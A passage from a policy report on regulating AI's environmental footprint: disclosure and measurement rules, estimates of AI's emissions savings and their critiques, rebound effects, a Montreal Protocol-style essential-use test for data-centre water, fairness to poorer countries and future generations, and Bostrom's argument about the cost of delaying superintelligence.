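| Instrument | Can one state act alone? | What agreement would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Yes, for sites on its territory and models offered there | Checks on data from foreign sites |
| **Measurement standards** | Yes | Figures that are comparable across countries |
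| **Impact assessment** | Yes | Joint studies of shared rivers and air |
| **Efficiency and clean-power rules** | Yes | Less reason for companies to relocate |
| **Water charges and local bans** | Yes | Little, unless the water crosses a border |
| **Emissions charges** | Yes, but self-interest favours a low one | A charge closer to the worldwide damage |
| **Cap on AI's global emissions** | No | A total, and each state's share of it |

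Private bodies such as the GHG Protocol and ISO can write measurement standards without a treaty, and governments can then refer to those standards in national law. This is quicker than negotiating between states, but it gives companies that respond to consultations a lot of influence over rules that may later bind them.

A jurisdiction with a large market can also obtain information from abroad on its own. An American company that trains a model in Texas and offers it in France must document the energy it used, because the AI Act applies to the sale. But the European Commission cannot send inspectors to Texas to read the meters without American consent, so it has to rely on the company's documents or make its own estimate.

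## What should decide when public benefit and environmental protection conflict?

Public benefit and environmental protection would not conflict over the climate if AI prevented more emissions than it caused. Two prominent estimates from 2025 suggest that it could by 2035, but neither shows that it does now. Many of the reductions would also come from tools much smaller than a leading general-purpose model. Even large cuts in carbon emissions would not refill a drained aquifer, so authorities still need a way to decide whether a project's benefits justify its harms.

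### How much could AI cut emissions?

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is around 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The cut would be four times the total emissions from data centres that year in the agency's central projection, and three times the total in its fastest-growth projection. The savings would come from many modest improvements in industry, transport and buildings. For example, software that adjusts heating and ventilation can save about 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5 to 10% more efficient.

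All of this assumes that companies adopt the tools widely, and the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure it. Many companies lack the data, equipment or skilled staff. If companies achieved only a quarter of the possible savings, AI would avoid about as much carbon dioxide as data centres emit in the central projection. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA later found the energy sector still struggling to adopt AI, while AI data centres grew rapidly.

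Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, reach a much higher figure from just three sectors:

| Sector | What AI would do | Emissions avoided in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Get more electricity from solar and wind farms | 1.8 |
| **Meat and dairy** | Make substitutes tastier and perhaps cheaper | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| **Cars** | Increase ride-sharing and the use of electric cars | 0.5 to 0.6 |
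| **Total** | | **3.2 to 5.4** |

They expect data centres to emit an extra 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year, and even the top of that range is below their lowest estimate of the emissions AI would save.

To predict sales of meat substitutes and electric cars, Stern and colleagues rate each product on its price, appeal and availability. They judge how far AI would improve those ratings by 2035, then convert the ratings into market shares based on the past growth of similar technologies. In their most ambitious scenario, substitutes take 27 to 50% of the market for meat and dairy, compared with 8 to 14% without AI. More than half of the highest estimate therefore depends on people replacing meat and dairy with products that AI helped to design.

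The power estimate assumes that AI raises the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. If AI achieved half of the estimated power saving and did nothing for meat substitutes, the total would fall to about 1.4 billion tonnes, less than the highest estimate for data centres. Stern and colleagues also make some assumptions that are unfavourable to AI, leaving out savings in other sectors and assuming that electricity grids get no cleaner. But they also leave out rebound effects and any help AI gives to polluting industries, such as oil extraction. Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the data are not openly available and are held by Systemiq, a consultancy where most of the team work.

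### The evidence behind the climate claims

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, taken from eight publications by Microsoft, Google, the IEA and Stern's team. He classed 97% as being about "traditional" AI, such as programs that forecast wind or recognise objects in satellite images. Only four were about consumer chatbots and similar tools, and he found no case where such a tool had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Yet in the industry scenarios he cites, generative AI, which produces text, images and video, uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

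Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Some of the remaining evidence was very weak. The IEA supported a claim about a cruise line's fuel savings with a website that names no human authors. For years, Google repeated an estimate that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10%. Joshi traced it to a consultancy's blog post based on the firm's "experience with clients". Google also compared the emissions from running its solar mapping tool with the full savings from rooftop panels installed with the tool's help, though many of those panels would presumably have been installed anyway.

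Campaign groups commissioned the review, and its findings are narrower than its title. Joshi counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions saved, so a trivial saving counts as much as an enormous one. He did not assess the models behind the billion-tonne estimates. He also classed language models built for a narrow purpose as traditional AI, which raises the 97% figure. A claim without a citation may still be true, and he accepts that some examples include measured cuts in emissions.

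His distinction between kinds of AI matters to anyone licensing an advanced system. A company that wants to train a large general-purpose model should get credit only for savings that need that model. If a small program can forecast the wind just as well, the forecast is no reason to approve the large model. General-purpose systems may also discover better batteries or cheaper clean power, as the company might argue, but an authority should treat that as a possible benefit of uncertain size.

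### Rebound effects

Rebound effects can reduce or reverse the savings from AI. Suppose route-planning software cuts the fuel a car needs per kilometre by 10%. If cheaper travel leads people to drive 4% further, they still use 6.4% less fuel. If they drive 12% further, they use slightly more than before.

The IEA warns that rebound effects could cancel AI's emissions savings, for instance if self-driving cars draw passengers away from trains and buses. Slow adoption and a modest rebound could together reduce the savings to the level of data centres' emissions in the central projection. If companies achieved half the possible savings and lost half of those to rebound, savings of 350 million tonnes would remain.

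Efficiency can also increase the use of AI. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models needed far less computing to train than comparable ones. DeepSeek quickly became popular and helped start a trend for models that reason at length before they answer. Such a model may generate 800 hidden tokens (small pieces of text) to produce an 80-token reply. Even if each token took 90% less energy, the reply would use about as much energy as one produced without hidden tokens at the old rate.

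This shows how a rebound could happen but does not measure one. Many of DeepSeek's users may have switched from less efficient models, and people might have wanted longer reasoning even at the old price because it produces better answers.

Nobody has measured AI's net effect on global emissions, because that would require knowing what people would have emitted without it. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), a study partly funded by Google DeepMind, describes the long-term effect as contested. Researchers have better evidence about the electricity data centres use and about savings from particular tools. An authority can reasonably give an applicant credit for measured savings, but it should discount forecast savings and check the results later.

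### Four ways to decide

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a dry valley. Its AI would read medical scans for clinics in poor countries and prevent 2,000 deaths a year, giving each person saved 30 more years of healthy life. Cooling would take 3 billion litres of groundwater a year from an aquifer that can spare only 1 billion. Officials estimate that local farms and households would lose $100 million a year as their wells ran dry. The site would run on solar power and batteries, so carbon emissions can be left aside.

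The authority could convert everything into money and add it up. If it values a year of healthy life at $5,000, the 60,000 years are worth $300 million, which exceeds the valley's losses by $200 million, so the project passes. At $1,500 a year, it would fail.

A single sum has the advantage of counting every effect, including the deaths that would follow from a refusal. But it allows a farmer to lose everything so that strangers gain, and the result depends on a price for life that people will dispute. Defenders can answer that stating such a price is better than leaving it implied. They can also give extra weight to poor people's losses, although someone has to choose that weight too.

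**Environmental limits.** The authority lets nobody take more than the aquifer can spare, so it refuses the project however many lives it would save. This protects the valley if forecasts of the health gains prove too optimistic, which matters because the aquifer may never recover. The drawback is that the authority must treat a slight excess like a huge one. It would have to stop a company that took 1% too much water to save thousands of people, but a company that close to the limit can usually find a way to use 1% less.

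**A minimum on both.** The authority could keep the water limit and also require the project to prevent at least 500 deaths a year. The scan-reading service meets the health requirement but still exceeds the water limit. Unlike a limit alone, this rule would also reject a data centre that used little water but only served adverts. The rule makes sense when the authority is giving away something scarce, such as the last connection to the grid. Applying it to every data centre would be excessive, since we don't require other businesses, such as shoe factories, to save lives.

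**Essential uses.** Finally, the authority could ban overdrawing the aquifer except for uses that are necessary for health or safety and have no workable alternative. Reading scans is plausibly necessary for health. But if, for an extra $13 million a year, the company could install a cooling system that uses almost no water, it would have an alternative, and the authority would refuse the exception.

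That alternative also changes the single sum, because spending $13 million to avoid $100 million of damage is plainly worthwhile. All four methods would then favour the same data centre with different cooling. They disagree in other cases:

| Project | One sum | Environmental limits | Minimum on both | Essential uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scans, low water use** | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
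| **Scans, high water use, alternative available** | Require the alternative | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Scans, high water use, no alternative** | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve for now |
| **Adverts, low water use** | Approve if worth the cost | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

An authority should therefore look for an alternative before debating principles. If there is none, much depends on whether the harm can be undone. Adding up benefits and costs is reasonable when money can repair the harm, as with the cost of a new power line. For a valley's drinking water, a firm limit with a narrow exception for essential uses seems better, because it protects residents without forcing officials to refuse a project that many lives depend on.

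### The Montreal Protocol's essential-use test

The essential-use test comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The parties to the treaty adopted the test in 1992, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. A use counts as essential only if it meets two conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual life.
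- There is no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

Before anyone could make more of the chemical, users had to do more than meet both conditions. They also had to take every economically feasible step to reduce their use and emissions, and show that existing or recycled stocks were insufficient.

A company had to persuade its government to nominate the use, according to the *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009) from the treaty's technology and economics panel (TEAP). TEAP reviewed each nomination, and the parties decided at their annual meeting. They later refused to authorise supplies for a common type of asthma inhaler unless the nominating government had submitted a plan with a date for ending its requests.

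Inhalers that sprayed medicine with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a major exception. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998) put annual world use at about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs for 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each. As manufacturers introduced dry powders and other propellants, governments needed fewer exemptions. The United States' allowance for CFCs fell from 4,263 tonnes in 1996 to 92 in 2010, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties*. China, which had a later deadline for phasing out CFCs, received its last allowance in 2015.

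The test worked well where governments had already agreed to end production, only a small fraction of uses needed an exception, and substitutes were in development. Patients kept their inhalers, and manufacturers still had a reason to develop replacements.

### Can an authority sort computing by use?

AI is harder to classify by purpose than inhalers, because an inhaler has only one use, while the same chips can read medical scans and generate adverts. To check how the chips are used, an inspector might have to look at what customers are doing, which would threaten medical privacy and trade secrets. A company could also move its medical work to the site that needs an exemption and its adverts to a site that doesn't, without changing what it does overall.

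Training a general-purpose model is even harder to classify, because nobody knows all its uses in advance. The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024), which covers harmful chemicals, lists scientific research among the uses that can count as critical to society. If an AI regulator adopted that list, almost any developer could describe its training run as research.

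A regulator can still sort uses of computing roughly. It could reserve part of a data centre for hospitals, or decide which customers lose service first when electricity runs short. Suppose only a tenth of the computing in the dry valley is used to read medical scans and the rest serves paying customers elsewhere. The medical part would need 300 million litres of water a year, which the aquifer can spare. The company could build that part in the valley and the rest somewhere wetter.

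The European Commission asks whether a particular use of a chemical is essential, not whether the finished product is. A harmful substance might be justified in a lamp for surgery but not in the same lamp at home. This approach suggests that it is better to assess specific practices in computing than computing as a whole. During a drought, a water authority could ask whether anyone needs to cool chips with drinking water. It could ask the same about diesel generators. Engineers can answer these questions, and the authority would not have to judge whether AI is essential or what each chatbot conversation is worth.

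### Countries that want their own computing

Environmental rules can be hardest on countries that have barely begun to build AI. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call this a "double penalty", because poorer countries lack both computing and the clean electricity to run it. They estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 model emitted 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in the United States, and would have emitted 750 tonnes in Sweden and 14,737 in India. A limit of 10,000 tonnes per training run would therefore allow it in the United States and Sweden but not in India, which has done far less than the United States to cause climate change.

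A poor country can also argue that renting a foreign model leaves it dependent on the supplier. But people in poor countries often suffer most from a warmer climate. Training the model in Sweden and sharing it could also give India most of the benefit at a fraction of the emissions. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues themselves worry that pursuing national AI adds to a wasteful global race.

But the cost of accommodating poorer countries is small. The run in India would emit about 14,000 tonnes more than the one in Sweden. At $200 a tonne, that is $2.8 million of damage, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, so rich countries could pay for cleaner power instead of asking India to give up the run. They could also follow the example of the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to stop using CFCs by 1996 but gave developing countries until 2010. This argument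 does not extend to local water, because a farmer whose well runs dry is no better off if the data centre belongs to her own country.

### People who bear the harm without the gains

In the dry valley, the patients abroad gain and the farmers lose. Supporters can point out that the project's benefits would cover full compensation for the farmers and still leave $200 million. Refusing the project would protect the farmers' incomes, but 2,000 patients would die each year, and they have done no more to deserve harm than the farmers have.

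However, compensation helps farmers only if they receive it. Most of the $300 million is the value of longer lives, not money that can be paid to them. The patients are poor, so the company or a donor would have to provide the $100 million a year. An authority could require the company to deposit the money before it starts pumping. If nobody will pay, the farmers would in effect be funding a health service for strangers.

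Money also cannot make up for some losses. A family may not want to leave land it has farmed for generations at any price, and polluted groundwater can make people ill before anyone notices. Galaz and colleagues note that communities harmed by electronic waste often lack legal protection or any way to seek redress from the companies responsible.

One answer is to let the affected community veto the project. That would give residents bargaining power, but it could also let a few thousand people block something that millions need, or hold out for an enormous payment. A veto is easier to defend when the project could go elsewhere, since the patients would then lose little. If the valley were the only possible site, an independent body should probably decide, with residents compensated for their losses in advance.

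### Future generations

People not yet born cannot vote, sue or accept compensation. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and some aquifers take thousands of years to refill, so a decision that suits everyone alive today may still be unfair to those who come later.

When benefits and harms are added into a single sum, the weight given to future people depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which a harm counts for less with each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today. At 1.5%, it counts as about $23. An official could reverse the decision by changing this one number, which most of the public will never see. A fixed environmental limit avoids this problem because the requirement that the aquifer last doesn't depend on the discount rate.

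Developers can reply that future people will inherit AI's benefits as well as its pollution. If AI helps cure cancer, everyone born afterwards gains, and richer generations may cope better with a changed climate. This is a strong argument for accepting damage that money or technology can repair, but a much weaker one for accepting the extinction of a species, which later wealth is unlikely to reverse.

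### The cost of delay to people alive now

Environmental rules may slow AI development, and delay also harms people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers what would be best for people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

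His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they could expect to live another 1,400. That is how long people would live if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the promise of extremely long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk, a delay is often best in his models, but usually only for months or a few years. He adds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

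Bostrom lists taxes on data centres among the policies that would probably slow AI. Suppose a strict cap on data centres' electricity use delayed superintelligence by a month. If superintelligence would have ended nearly all deaths, about 5 million more people would die because of the delay. Even if the chance of success were only 10%, the expected loss would be half a million lives, which is a serious objection to the cap.

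In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this way of thinking leaves out future generations, who would never exist if superintelligence killed everyone. He also doubts that most people would accept a large risk of extinction for the chance of a very long life, and thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. He also cites his earlier work, which showed that if future people's interests count, very long delays can be justified when they reduce the risk of extinction.

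Delay can save existing people as well. If an extra month lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million lives on average, more than the 5 million lost to the delay. But an electricity cap is a poor way to reduce that risk. Bostrom argues that a pause is most useful late in development, when researchers have a nearly finished system to test. A cap would slow the work much earlier, and could push it to countries with weaker rules.

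The argument from delay also applies much less to local rules than to broad ones. Making one company spend $13 million on better cooling or moving a data centre to a wetter region will not noticeably postpone a cure for cancer, but a national cap or a long moratorium might. A government considering a cap or moratorium should estimate how much useful work it would delay and for how long. Officials protecting a valley's wells can reasonably make their decision without considering superintelligence.
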